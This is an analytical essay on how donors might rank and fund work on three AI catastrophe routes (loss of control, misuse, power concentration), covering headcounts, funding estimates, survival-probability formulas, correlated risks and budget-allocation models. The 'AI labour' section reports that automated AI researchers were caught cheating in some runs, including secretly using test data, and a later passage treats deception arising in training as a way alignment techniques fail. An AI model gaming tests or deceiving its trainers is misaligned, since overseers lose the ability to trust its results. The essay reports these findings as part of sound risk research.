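For anyone who cares about overall survival, the study's most important gap is that it did not assess joint probability. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading 18 risks above 10% as a high chance that at least one catastrophe will happen, since the outcomes are likely to be correlated. Taken alone, the three business-as-usual figures would fit any chance from 21%, if the other two catastrophes only ever happened alongside misuse, to 56%, if no two ever happened together. (The panel did not estimate this range, which follows from the three figures.)

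### How far a route responds to more work

To turn a route's risk into a score, an analyst also needs to know how much of that risk would disappear if more people worked on it. The gap between the two scenarios seems to measure this responsiveness. Pragmatic mitigations reduce the panel's estimate by about 8 points for loss of control (about 47% of the original risk), 9 for misuse (43%) and 7 for power concentration (39%).

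Saeri and colleagues say they can't tell what causes the differences. Experts may think some risks are easier to reduce, or they may know of mitigations already under way. Higher risks also have more room to fall. The researchers did not ask experts which mitigations would work or how tractable each risk was. They deliberately kept their description of pragmatic mitigations brief, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

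The biggest obstacle is that the scenario doesn't specify how much effort the mitigations would take. Suppose they would take two doublings of present effort for misuse, but five for power concentration, which starts from a few dozen people. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling would remove about 21% of today's misuse risk but only 8% of today's power concentration risk, even though the panel expects similar reductions overall. The gap can still serve as a rough check. An analyst who assumes that doubling the effort on power concentration would remove half the risk is more optimistic about a single doubling than the panel was about a whole set of mitigations.

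A better approach would be to ask experts what would happen if the number of people on one route doubled while the others stayed as they are. The answer depends partly on whether money can buy more good work. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) covers 403 consulting firms with about 3.3 million employees and gives a median estimate of 1,121 employees with the skills of a machine learning researcher (80% interval 252 to 3,165). The study also approached 97 companies for a work trial. Twenty applied, eight were invited, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical AI safety work. There seem to be people to hire for technical research, though probably not thousands of them at these firms. The trial provides no evidence about whether a funder could as easily find people to draft limits on executive power.

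### Counting people

Most published counts of effort cover AI safety as a whole. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, puts the field in 2025 at about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 technical and 500 non-technical. These figures come from a September 2025 list of organisations. The list has 645 technical staff at 70 organisations, including a few that have closed, and 489 non-technical staff at 45. The list's compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites.

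The list overcounts some groups and undercounts others. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group listed with 10 technical staff, put the real number at about 18. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of them worked on topics relevant to advanced AI. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in the other. The list also misses people who do safety research at places that don't describe themselves as safety organisations. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* draws on a source that refers to "a few thousand" people working on major AI risks, though not all of them work on AI systems that seek power.

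The counts diverge most for AI companies. The 2025 list gives Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta 110 safety staff between them, 90 technical and 20 non-technical. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that 373 people at the AI companies focus on safety, or 3.4% of staff. It counts about 200 at OpenAI alone, where the 2025 list counts 25. Hiring may explain some of that difference, but the column doesn't define "safety", and the word can cover jobs that belong to different routes, such as alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, the moderation of users and policy work.

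Publications are another way to measure the companies' effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* goes through every entry on the OpenAI and Anthropic blogs and in Google DeepMind's index of publications. This method covers only the research that companies choose to publish. It will probably undercount misuse prevention, because a company has good reasons not to explain how its safeguards against bioweapons work.

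Government teams are fairly small. The list has 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 of them technical, 50 at the European AI Office, and 10 at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Longterm Wiki puts the UK institute's technical staff at only about 30, perhaps because the entry is older. A count of safety institutes leaves out the police, intelligence agencies and regulators who would deal with an attack or an attempt to seize power.

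The university groups on the technical list have about 130 people in total, which must be too low, since many academics write about AI safety without belonging to a group with that name. Their research topics have also changed. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified safety papers by topic and found that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, fell from 55.9% of them in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. Defending models from attack helps prevent misuse, so academic effort on that route has probably grown faster than the number of people who say they work on it.

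### Counting money

Financial totals are even less certain than headcounts. One Longterm Wiki page puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110–130 million in 2024, while another, *Safety Research & Resources*, gives $150–400 million a year for the whole field. Both figures are second-hand, and neither is broken down by route. The second page also gives a 1 to 10,000 ratio of safety to capabilities spending. By its own funding estimate, that would put capabilities spending at $1.5 trillion a year or more, so the ratio is best ignored.

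Funding estimates can easily omit government money. Longterm Wiki gives the UK institute a budget of about £50 million a year, equal to roughly half of all philanthropic funding on the site's own figures. Comparable figures for other countries are harder to find. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national capacity, includes a criterion for whether a government has dedicated funding for safety research, but a country could meet it with a programme of almost any size.

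Recent pledges could substantially change these funding estimates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions to AI resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. If the foundation spent a tenth of that on resilience over ten years, that would be $250 million a year, about twice the philanthropic total for 2024. Much of the money might help with misuse, since resilience includes defences against attacks. But the foundation hasn't spent it yet, and a donor should count a pledge only to the extent that they expect it to fund work relevant to the route.

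Money may be the wrong unit for AI companies, where researchers compete for computing power (compute) as well as salaries. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that devotes 5% of its compute to safety research, 50% to capability research and 45% to customers. The 5% is an assumption, not a measurement. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. Gan also points out that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and that genuine safety research can advance capabilities.

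### How a route's rank depends on the count

The 2025 list shows how much the choice of what to count can matter. Of its roughly 620 active technical staff, 21 work at organisations labelled "AI security", the label closest to misuse. Another 100 work at organisations that evaluate models, often for both misuse and loss of control. Two work on "lock-in risk", which is close to power concentration. The remaining 500 or so mostly work on loss of control, though some of their research on jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) also helps prevent misuse.

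The table combines these numbers with the earlier figure of 40 people working on power concentration. The method of assigning people to routes is only illustrative.

| Who counts | Loss of control | Misuse | Power concentration | Fewest people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | 500 | 21 | 40 | Misuse |
| Specialists, with evaluators counted towards both technical routes | 600 | 121 | 40 | Power concentration |
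| As above, with all non-technical staff counted towards power concentration | 600 | 121 | 489 | Misuse |
| As above, with all non-technical staff counted towards every route | 1,090 | 610 | 489 | Power concentration |

The most neglected route changes with every row. If returns are logarithmic and all else is equal, an extra person working on misuse achieves about twice as much as one working on power concentration in the first row, but only a third as much in the second. Loss of control has the most people in every row, so its rank as the least neglected route is more reliable. But it has about 15 times as many people as power concentration in the second row and only 1.2 times as many in the third.

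The third row is surely wrong, since most policy staff don't spend their time on power grabs. The fourth is more plausible than it looks, because a good law might help with every route. The second is probably closest to what people mean when they call power concentration neglected, but it counts no policy work toward misuse. Until someone asks the people on the list how they divide their time, an analyst should work with a range and check whether the decision changes anywhere within it.

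### AI labour

None of these counts includes work done by AI systems, which is becoming a serious omission for some kinds of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, flattery of users, compliance with jailbreaks and power-seeking. For each failure, five of these researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and shared the result with the others.

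The best methods reduced all ten failures on tests that the automated researchers had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and it took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

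An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study's human researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five automated researchers working for the full 48 hours cost $960, excluding the chips that trained the small models, and one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. A company could therefore add a great deal of this work without hiring anyone, and a headcount of its safety team would miss the increase. In Gan's model, total compute doubles every six months, so the compute for safety research also doubles if its share stays at 5%.

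Chen and colleagues say that the comparison with people was not quite fair. The human researchers had no chance to test and improve their ideas, while the automated result was the best of about 150 attempts. Monitoring also caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including attempts to use test data secretly. *How much technical talent is there?*, published five months earlier, reported that no AI model had passed its work trial for technical safety work.

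All ten failures also had public benchmarks, so the automated researchers could tell whether they were making progress. Much of alignment research has no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on these harder tasks could look convincing while containing critical errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. A developer might then release a dangerous system, believing it was safe. In that case, more automated work could lower the chance of surviving loss of control, and counting its hours as effort would make the route look better protected than it is.

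An analyst should count AI labour separately for each task, and only where someone can check the results. Suppose 200 people research measurable failures, and automated researchers do as much work on them as another 1,000 people would. One more person then adds 1/1,200 to the total effort instead of 1/200, so the work is six times less neglected than it looks from the headcount alone. For research that nobody can yet check, the human headcount is still the better guide.

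Work to prevent misuse should benefit too, since jailbreaks were among the failures that the automated researchers reduced. But none of the ten failures involved a person using AI to seize power, and more experiments can't limit a president's authority. AI systems could help draft laws or look for loopholes in them, but people still have to pass and enforce those laws. If compute for safety research keeps growing, power concentration will probably become more neglected relative to the other two routes, even if the number of people working on each stays the same.

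## Calculating the value of work on one route when survival depends on all of them

An analyst can give each route a three-factor score by multiplying figures for its risk, its funding and how much more work would help. But humanity has to survive all three routes, so the scores need a correction for the chance that another route leads to catastrophe. The correction takes one line of algebra and can change which route ranks first.

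### From route survival to overall survival

As in the two-route example, assume for now that the routes are independent and that work on one leaves the risk from the others unchanged. With power concentration added as route 3, overall survival is:

S = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

A grant that raises s₁ by 0.01 raises S by 0.01 × s₂ × s₃. The product s₂ × s₃ is the chance of surviving the other two routes, and it equals S / s₁. The same reasoning works for any route i:

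gain in S per dollar = S × (gain in sᵢ per dollar) / sᵢ

The gain in sᵢ per dollar is what the three-factor score estimates if the analyst takes a route's own risk as its importance. The correction multiplies that score by S / sᵢ. Under logarithmic returns, the gain in sᵢ per dollar is bᵢ / Rᵢ, where Rᵢ is current spending on the route and bᵢ is the gain from one unit of log spending. Neglectedness therefore stays in the formula as 1 / Rᵢ:

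gain in S per dollar = S × bᵢ / (sᵢ × Rᵢ)

Because the formula divides by sᵢ, it gives more value to work on routes that humanity is less likely to survive. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an extreme example with two catastrophes, one with a 4% chance of survival and the other with 40%. The chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the first figure from 4% to 9% increases overall survival to 3.6%, while raising the second from 40% to 80% increases it to 3.2%. The 5-point gain helps more because it more than doubles the chance of surviving the first catastrophe, while the 40-point gain only doubles the chance of surviving the second.

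A forum post, *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, applies the same rule to people choosing a career. It advises them to pick the cause where they would most reduce total existential risk, even if they could reduce another individual risk by more. In the post's example, AI has a 90% chance of ending the world, biological risks 10% and asteroids 1%. The chance of surviving AI is therefore 10%, and the chance of surviving biological risks is 90%, so a person would have to be nine times as good at reducing biological risks as at reducing AI risk to justify working on them instead.

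Few people know these probabilities with any confidence. The post shows that an analyst can use average estimates in the formula, as long as the uncertainties about different causes are independent. A commenter doubted that they are independent, since one unknown, such as whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, affects several risks. The author replied that our uncertainty about AI is probably unrelated to our uncertainty about pandemics. That may be fair, but independence is harder to believe for three risks that all come from AI.

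### Three routes with numbers

In this invented example, the world spends $200 million a year on loss of control, $100 million on misuse and $50 million on power concentration. The probabilities of surviving each route are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, respectively. The probability of surviving all three is their product, 0.432.

Increasing log spending by one unit means multiplying the budget by about 2.72, so doubling the budget increases log spending by about 0.69 units. If one unit raises s₁ by 0.06, doubling the budget for loss of control would raise s₁ from 0.6 to about 0.64. Doubling the budget for misuse would raise s₂ from 0.9 to about 0.925, and doubling it for power concentration would raise s₃ from 0.8 to about 0.807.

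| | Loss of control | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route survival | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Annual spending | $200m | $100m | $50m |
| Gain in route survival per unit of log spending | 0.06 | 0.036 | 0.01 |
| Gain in route survival from $1m (uncorrected score) | 0.00030 | 0.00036 | 0.00020 |
| Chance of surviving the other two routes | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Gain in overall survival from $1m, in percentage points | 0.0216 | 0.0173 | 0.0108 |

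Power concentration comes last on the uncorrected score because extra money achieves so little there, even though it is the most neglected risk. Another $1 million raises spending on it by 2%, compared with 1% for misuse and 0.5% for loss of control, so a donor who looked only at neglectedness would choose it.

The uncorrected score is the product of importance, tractability and neglectedness. For misuse, importance is the 0.1 chance of catastrophe. Tractability is 0.36, the share of that risk that one unit of log spending would remove. Neglectedness is 1/100 per $1 million. Multiplying them gives 0.00036, the highest of the three scores.

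The correction puts loss of control first, because someone saved from a loss of control has a 0.72 chance of surviving the other two routes, compared with 0.48 for someone saved from a misuse catastrophe. Misuse was ahead by a factor of 1.2 before the correction, and loss of control is ahead by a factor of 1.25 after it.

Which route comes first depends on s₁, the chance that humanity survives loss of control. If the gain from $1 million stays at 0.00030, loss of control comes first when s₁ is below 0.75, and misuse comes first above that. But an analyst who raises s₁ may also have to lower the gain, since less risk is left to remove. If one unit of log spending always removes 15% of the remaining risk, as it does at s₁ = 0.6, the threshold falls to about 0.65. Analysts should choose between these two assumptions about the gain before they test other values of s₁.

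### What the other routes change

Suppose new evidence suggests that alignment is much harder than people thought, and s₁ falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Overall survival halves to 0.216. The value of spending $1 million on misuse or power concentration also halves, to 0.0086 and 0.0054 percentage points respectively, even though nothing has changed in either field.

Misuse still beats power concentration by the same factor of 1.6. Both values contain S, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

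value of route 2 / value of route 3 = (gain in s₂ per dollar / s₂) / (gain in s₃ per dollar / s₃)

To rank two routes, an analyst therefore needs only the proportional increase in the probability of surviving each route that the same spending would produce. In the example, $1 million raises s₁ by 0.05% of its value, s₂ by 0.04% and s₃ by 0.025%. Two donors who disagree completely about alignment can still agree on whether to fund work on misuse or on power concentration.

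They may disagree about whether to fund either. Suppose a donor thinks $1 million of malaria nets does as much good as raising overall survival by 0.012 percentage points. With s₁ at 0.6, work on misuse is worth more than the nets, at 0.0173. With s₁ at 0.3, it is worth less. The donor can't compare work on misuse with malaria nets without an opinion about alignment, because the benefit of the nets doesn't depend on S in the same way. (Even this is a simplification, since a child saved from malaria could later die in an AI catastrophe, but by then the nets would have bought some years of life.)

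Unlike malaria nets, asteroid defence can be treated as a fourth route, because people saved from an asteroid also have to survive AI. A donor can therefore compare it with work on misuse without knowing s₁. The level of S matters when the value of one option depends on survival and the value of the other doesn't.

The correction changes the ratio of two routes' scores by the ratio of their survival probabilities, which is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, for misuse and loss of control. If every route's survival probability is at least 0.5, the correction can't exceed a factor of two. It could easily reverse a close ranking like the one in the example, but not a 25-fold advantage in neglectedness unless some other factor had already offset most of that advantage.

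### Why importance does not add up

Analysts often measure a problem's importance by how much better off the world would be if it disappeared. Eliminating the risk of losing control would raise overall survival from 0.432 to 0.72, a gain of 0.288. Eliminating power concentration alone would add 0.108, and misuse alone 0.048. These gains total 0.444, but eliminating all three risks together would add 0.568.

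The missing 0.124 comes from worlds in which more than one catastrophe would happen. Solving only one problem doesn't save those worlds, so none of the three separate estimates includes them. Adding the original risks of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.7, which is too high because it counts those worlds more than once.

The value of solving one problem therefore depends on which others have already been solved. Eliminating the risk from power concentration first adds 0.108 to the probability of survival, but eliminating it after the other two adds 0.2. Neither figure alone measures the importance of power concentration, so the calculation doesn't give funders a unique way to divide credit among the fields. The marginal formula avoids this problem because it holds the other routes at their current risk levels and measures only the effect of the next dollar.

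Comparing raw probabilities also understates the importance of the larger risks. In the example, loss of control is four times as likely as misuse to cause a catastrophe, but eliminating it adds six times as much to overall survival. Eliminating a route adds S × (1 − sᵢ) / sᵢ, where S is the overall chance of survival and sᵢ is the chance of surviving that route. Routes should therefore be compared by their odds of catastrophe, which are 0.4/0.6 for loss of control and 0.1/0.9 for misuse.

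*A critique of The Precipice*, a commentary on the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book about existential risk, uses the ratio of two risks' probabilities to approximate the relative value of eliminating them. If rogue AI has a one in six chance of causing extinction and an asteroid has a one in 100,000 chance, eliminating the AI risk is at least 17,000 times as valuable. Using the ratio of their odds instead gives a figure of about 20,000. The approximation is good enough in this case because the difference wouldn't change anyone's decision.

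### When the risks are small

The correction hardly matters if every risk is small, as Vasco Grilo objected on the EA Forum when Elga introduced the study there. One of the study's examples has three disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves a 0.08% chance of surviving all three. Grilo thinks the chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100%, in which case one can simply add the reductions in each risk.

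Elga agreed about risks very close to zero, and mentioned that Ord makes the same observation in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. Grilo replied that the risks don't have to be that small. For two risks r₁ and r₂, the gain in overall survival from reducing both a little is approximately:

(1 − r₂) × (reduction in r₁) + (1 − r₁) × (reduction in r₂)

If neither risk is above 10%, both multipliers are between 0.9 and 1, and leaving them out makes little difference.

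Elga answered with two examples. If the chance of survival is 90% on one route and 99% on the other, a small gain on the first raises overall survival 10% more than the same gain on the second. If the chance on the first route is 80% instead, the difference is about 24%. He accepted that the effect is modest when survival is above 90%.

Grilo is right about rankings at this level of risk. Estimates of how far a route responds to more work can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, so a 10% correction matters little by comparison. The correction would be small even with the higher estimates from the expert panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed. If we took the panel's business-as-usual estimates of 17%, 21% and 18% as the chances of failing on each route, the highest chance of surviving a route would be only 5% greater than the lowest. The ranking correction depends on how unequal the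 risks are, and the panel's estimates, though high, are nearly equal.

The correction can still lower scores a good deal. On the same figures, the chance of surviving misuse and power concentration is 0.79 × 0.82, or 0.65, so work on loss of control is worth about a third less than its uncorrected score. The discount also grows with the number of risks. With ten independent risks of 10% each, a person saved from one has only a 39% chance of surviving the other nine. The discount therefore matters to a donor comparing AI work with malaria nets, even if each risk seems modest.

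Small risks also accumulate if they recur. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes considers an intervention that permanently halves the annual chance of extinction. Halving it from 50% to 25% adds two years to humanity's expected survival, while halving it from 1% to 0.5% adds 100 years.

The same reasoning extends to two routes. If the only route has a 1% annual risk, halving that risk adds 100 years to expected survival. If a second route also has a 1% annual risk, halving the first risk cuts the total from 2% to 1.5% and raises expected survival from 50 years to 67, a gain of only about 17 years. Each annual risk is far below Grilo's 10%, yet the second route removes five-sixths of the value of work on the first. The ranking doesn't change, because equal cuts in either annual risk are worth the same.

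How much this matters depends on how long the danger lasts. Howes's calculation assumes that the annual risk never changes again. If the danger from AI passes within a few decades, the analyst should estimate the chance of surviving each route over that whole period and multiply those probabilities as before. Annual risk estimates of 1% shouldn't go into the formula as though they covered the whole period.

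### Catastrophes that happen together

The assumption that the risks are independent is the hardest to defend. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises people who work on these risks for treating them as essentially separate, citing a Cambridge research fellowship that sorted its fellows into groups such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. Ord expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks", according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes. The notes also say that he suggests checking how much correlation matters by comparing the answers for independent, fully correlated and fully anti-correlated risks.

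We can apply this to the three-route example by imagining ten equally likely futures. Four would contain a loss of control, two a lasting concentration of power and one a misuse catastrophe.

In the fully correlated case, the catastrophes overlap as much as they can. The one future with a misuse catastrophe also has the other two, and both futures with a power grab also have a loss of control. Six of the ten futures are safe, so S is 0.6. Preventing misuse or power grabs would not raise S, because those futures would still have a loss of control. This is the strict weakest-link case, where overall survival equals the lowest route survival and work on the other two routes has no value.

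In the anti-correlated case, seven futures have exactly one catastrophe each and three have none, so S is 0.3. Preventing a catastrophe on any route makes that future safe, so the uncorrected score is exactly right.

The last three columns give the gain in overall survival from $1 million, in percentage points.

| How the catastrophes overlap | Overall survival | Loss of control | Misuse | Power concentration |
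|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 0.6 | 0.0300 | 0 | 0 |
| As often as chance would have it | 0.432 | 0.0216 | 0.0173 | 0.0108 |
| Never | 0.3 | 0.0300 | 0.0360 | 0.0200 |

Loss of control comes first in two rows, misuse in one, and power concentration in none. A donor who thinks the risks are positively correlated, as Ord does, can be more confident about choosing loss of control than its small lead in the middle row suggests.

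The top row depends on which futures the extra work would save. Of the four futures with a loss of control, two have no other catastrophe. Alignment research raises overall survival only when it succeeds in one of those two. If it helps the easier cases first, loss of control remains the only route worth funding until s₁ reaches 0.8, when power concentration becomes equally limiting. Reaching 0.8 would take about 28 times the present budget, at 0.06 per unit of log spending.

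The formula depends on what would have happened otherwise, so the fact that civilisation can only end once doesn't make the bottom row correct. If a world that loses control of AI in 2035 would otherwise have had a misuse catastrophe in 2040, preventing the loss of control gives it only five more years. The right question for experts is therefore how likely a misuse catastrophe would be if no other catastrophe happened first. An analyst who instead asks how likely misuse is to be what ends civilisation will get probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, and will wrongly conclude that solving one problem saves every world it would have destroyed.

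Reality is probably somewhere between the first two rows. Suppose that half of all futures are careful and half are careless, and that the routes are independent within each kind.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route survival in careful futures | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Route survival in careless futures | 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

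The averages are the same as before, but the overall probability of survival rises from 0.432 to 0.479 because the catastrophes now tend to occur in the same futures. If $1 million is equally effective in both kinds of future, its value on each route stays within about 6% of the value under independence, at 0.0220 percentage points for loss of control, 0.0184 for misuse and 0.0111 for power concentration.

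It matters much more which futures the grant works in. A misuse grant with twice the effect in careful futures and none in careless ones is worth 0.0274 percentage points. If those effects are reversed, it is worth 0.0094 percentage points. Both grants raise s₂ by the same amount on average, but a careful future is nearly three times as likely to survive the other two routes. The first grant would be worth more than an ordinary grant for loss of control, and the second would be worth less than an ordinary grant for power concentration.

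This is an awkward result for some kinds of safety work. A safeguard that only conscientious companies adopt does most of its good in futures that were likely to go well. A law that forces reckless companies to take basic precautions may prevent more misuse catastrophes, but more of the people it saves will face disaster from another route. (If the same law also makes those companies less likely to lose control of their systems, it has a cross effect, and the calculation has to count that too.)

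### Layers of defence within a route

The formula works differently for several layers of defence against the same catastrophe. One working layer is enough to prevent that catastrophe, whereas survival requires avoiding disaster on every route that could cause one on its own.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and recover if it does. They write the probability of extinction from a given risk as:

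p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g the chance that it then gets past response, and e the chance that it then gets past resilience. Halving any of the three halves p, so they advise funders to compare relative changes in these probabilities and ask which one they can halve the most times. A layer that is almost certain to fail may be a poor target. For example, if a large asteroid hits the Earth, there may be little anyone can do to keep the damage from becoming global, so money would be better spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies.

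Suppose the 0.1 risk from misuse in the three-route example comes from c = 0.4, g = 0.5 and e = 0.5. Better screening of DNA orders that lowers c to 0.3 would reduce the risk by 0.025. If governments had already lowered g to 0.25 by responding better to outbreaks, the same screening would reduce the risk by only 0.0125. The better response halves the value of screening because it would have contained many of the outbreaks that screening prevents.

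The same improvement in response makes work on loss of control more valuable. It lowers misuse risk from 0.1 to 0.05, so s₂ rises to 0.95 and the value of spending $1 million on loss of control rises by about 6%. A strong layer of defence on one route is therefore a reason to spend less on that route's other layers and more on other routes. Analysts who describe all AI safety work as "layers of defence" can easily conclude the opposite.

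Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss only how to divide money between the layers for a given risk or group of risks, and say nothing about the best division between different risks. Howes combines the two structures in one formula. For three routes with three layers each, it is:

S = (1 − c₁g₁e₁) × (1 − c₂g₂e₂) × (1 − c₃g₃e₃)

Howes suggested studying how halving one layer's chance of failure would affect the total, but wasn't sure that anything useful would come of it. It does show that the same halving is worth more on some routes than on others. In the example, halving any layer's chance of failure on loss of control would raise the overall chance of survival by 0.144, compared with 0.054 for power concentration and 0.024 for misuse. The gain is the same for every layer within a route, but it is six times as large for loss of control as for misuse. Funders should compare proportional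 falls in the chance of failure when they choose between layers, and proportional rises in the chance of survival when they choose between routes.

Layers can also fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 0.1, the same as with a single technique.

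Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three techniques that companies could adopt cheaply are vulnerable to five or six of these conditions: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI system, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Deception that appears early in training could defeat all three, and so could advances in capability. Human ratings would become unreliable once a system was far more capable than the raters, while the other two techniques could fail if capability jumped suddenly from one generation of systems to the next. Six of the seven techniques could also fail if good behaviour in training didn't carry over to new situations. These are theoretical judgements, which Dung and Mai call highly exploratory, so they are better evidence that failures overlap than of how often they would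 overlap.

Shared failures like these should lower an analyst's estimate of s₁. If two techniques each fail 63% of the time, the chance of surviving the route is 0.6 if they fail independently, but only 0.37 if they always fail together. Using 0.37 instead of 0.6 in the three-route example would reduce the value of work on both misuse and power concentration by almost 40%.

One of the seven conditions is an unwillingness to adopt safety measures that make a system more expensive or less capable. Dung and Mai apply it only to alignment, but a company that rejects such measures for alignment may also reject safeguards against misuse. This unwillingness is one plausible source of the careless futures described earlier, and a reason to expect catastrophes on different routes to overlap.

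Overlap can lower or raise the chance of survival, depending on where it occurs. A route becomes more dangerous if the techniques protecting it tend to fail in the same futures. But if the three catastrophes tend to happen in the same futures, and each is as likely as before, more futures escape all of them. An analyst who expects companies to be careless about everything should therefore first lower each route's survival probability to reflect the shared failures, then adjust S for overlap between the routes. Raising S without first lowering those probabilities would wrongly imply that carelessness makes survival more likely.

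## Dividing a budget among the routes

A donor can use the marginal formula to work out where the next $1 million would do the most good. Dividing hundreds of millions is harder, because each grant raises the chance of surviving one route, which changes the value of the next grant to every route.

### A model with linear returns

Elga and colleagues, whose example of two catastrophes appeared in the last section, solved this problem for a simple case. They assume that the risks are independent and that returns are linear, so every dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by the same amount. Each risk has a baseline chance of survival, s, and an addressability, a, which is how much that chance rises per unit of spending. If v is the amount spent on each risk, overall survival is:

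S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

The funder has a fixed budget, T, and wants to make S as large as possible. Elga and colleagues also assume that T is too small to eliminate any of the risks.

The solution depends on the ratio s/a, which they call complacency and write as c. Complacency is high if humanity will probably survive the risk anyway, or if money does little to reduce it. Spending v on a risk raises its complacency from c to c + v, and the next dollar then increases the chance of surviving that risk by a proportion of 1/(c + v). The chance of surviving all the risks rises by the same proportion, so each dollar should go to the risk with the lowest complacency. Once its complacency matches the next lowest, the funder divides the money equally between the two, and so on until the budget runs out. The risks with the highest complacency may get nothing.

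In symbols, each risk that gets any money receives:

vᵢ = T/k + (c̄ − cᵢ)

Here k is the number of risks that get money, and c̄ is their average complacency. Each gets an equal share of the budget, minus the amount by which its complacency exceeds the average or plus the amount by which it falls below. To find k, we start with all the risks. If the formula gives zero or less to the risk with the highest complacency, we drop it and calculate again.

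Suppose there are two risks with survival of 0.2 and 0.5, and spending the whole budget of 1 on either would add 0.4. Complacency is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, for the first risk and 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, for the second. The average is 0.875, so the first risk gets 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875 of the budget and the second gets 0.125. (These inputs are invented.)

| Division of the budget | Survival, first risk | Survival, second risk | Overall survival |
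|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the second risk | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Half each | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Everything on the first risk | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.875 and 0.125 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.3025 |

The two survival probabilities add up to 1.1 in every row. A funder who added up the improvements, as one can with separable problems, would rate the four divisions equally, even though the best gives humanity a 30% chance of survival and the worst 18%.

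The second risk gets nothing until the funder has spent 0.75 on the first, which is the gap between the two complacencies. With a budget of 0.7, the funder should therefore spend all of it on the first risk. A third risk that humanity has a 0.9 chance of surviving, which the whole budget would raise only to 0.95, would have a complacency of 18. It would get nothing, and the other two would keep their shares. The third risk may still be serious, but money does far more good on the other two.

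A risk with low addressability can still deserve most of the budget. In Elga and colleagues' example, the choice was between raising a 4% chance of survival to 9% and raising a 40% chance to 80%. If either improvement would take the whole budget, money adds eight times as many percentage points on the second risk. But complacency is 0.8 for the first risk and 1 for the second, so the first should get 60% of the money. Overall survival is then 3.92%, compared with 3.6% if everything goes to the first risk and 3.2% if everything goes to the second. (The 60% and the 3.92% are not in the paper.)

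The budgets in these examples greatly change the chance of survival, which few real budgets could do. Suppose instead that the whole budget would raise one route's survival from 0.90 to 0.91, or another's from 0.95 to 0.96. Their complacencies are 90 and 95, and the whole budget would close only 1 of the 5 points between them, so the first route gets everything. Vasco Grilo, who thinks the risks of near-term extinction are small, told Elga that if returns didn't diminish he would spend all the money on the risk it would reduce most. With linear returns, a modest budget should be almost as concentrated when risks are complementary as when they are separable. A funder who wants to divide money between AI risks needs a reason besides complementarity, and the usual one is diminishing returns.

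### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues also tested whether people divide money this way without seeing the formula. Participants in the United States played the director of an organisation that reduces existential risk, and divided a hypothetical $100 million among three independent disasters. They saw each disaster's probability and how much spending the whole budget on it would lower that probability. Each participant did six of 120 such tasks. The researchers analysed answers from 2,072 people across two experiments, 783 of them in the first.

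People in the first experiment spread the money too evenly. The study measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get equal amounts. Participants' allocations averaged 1.03, while the optimal allocations averaged 0.83.

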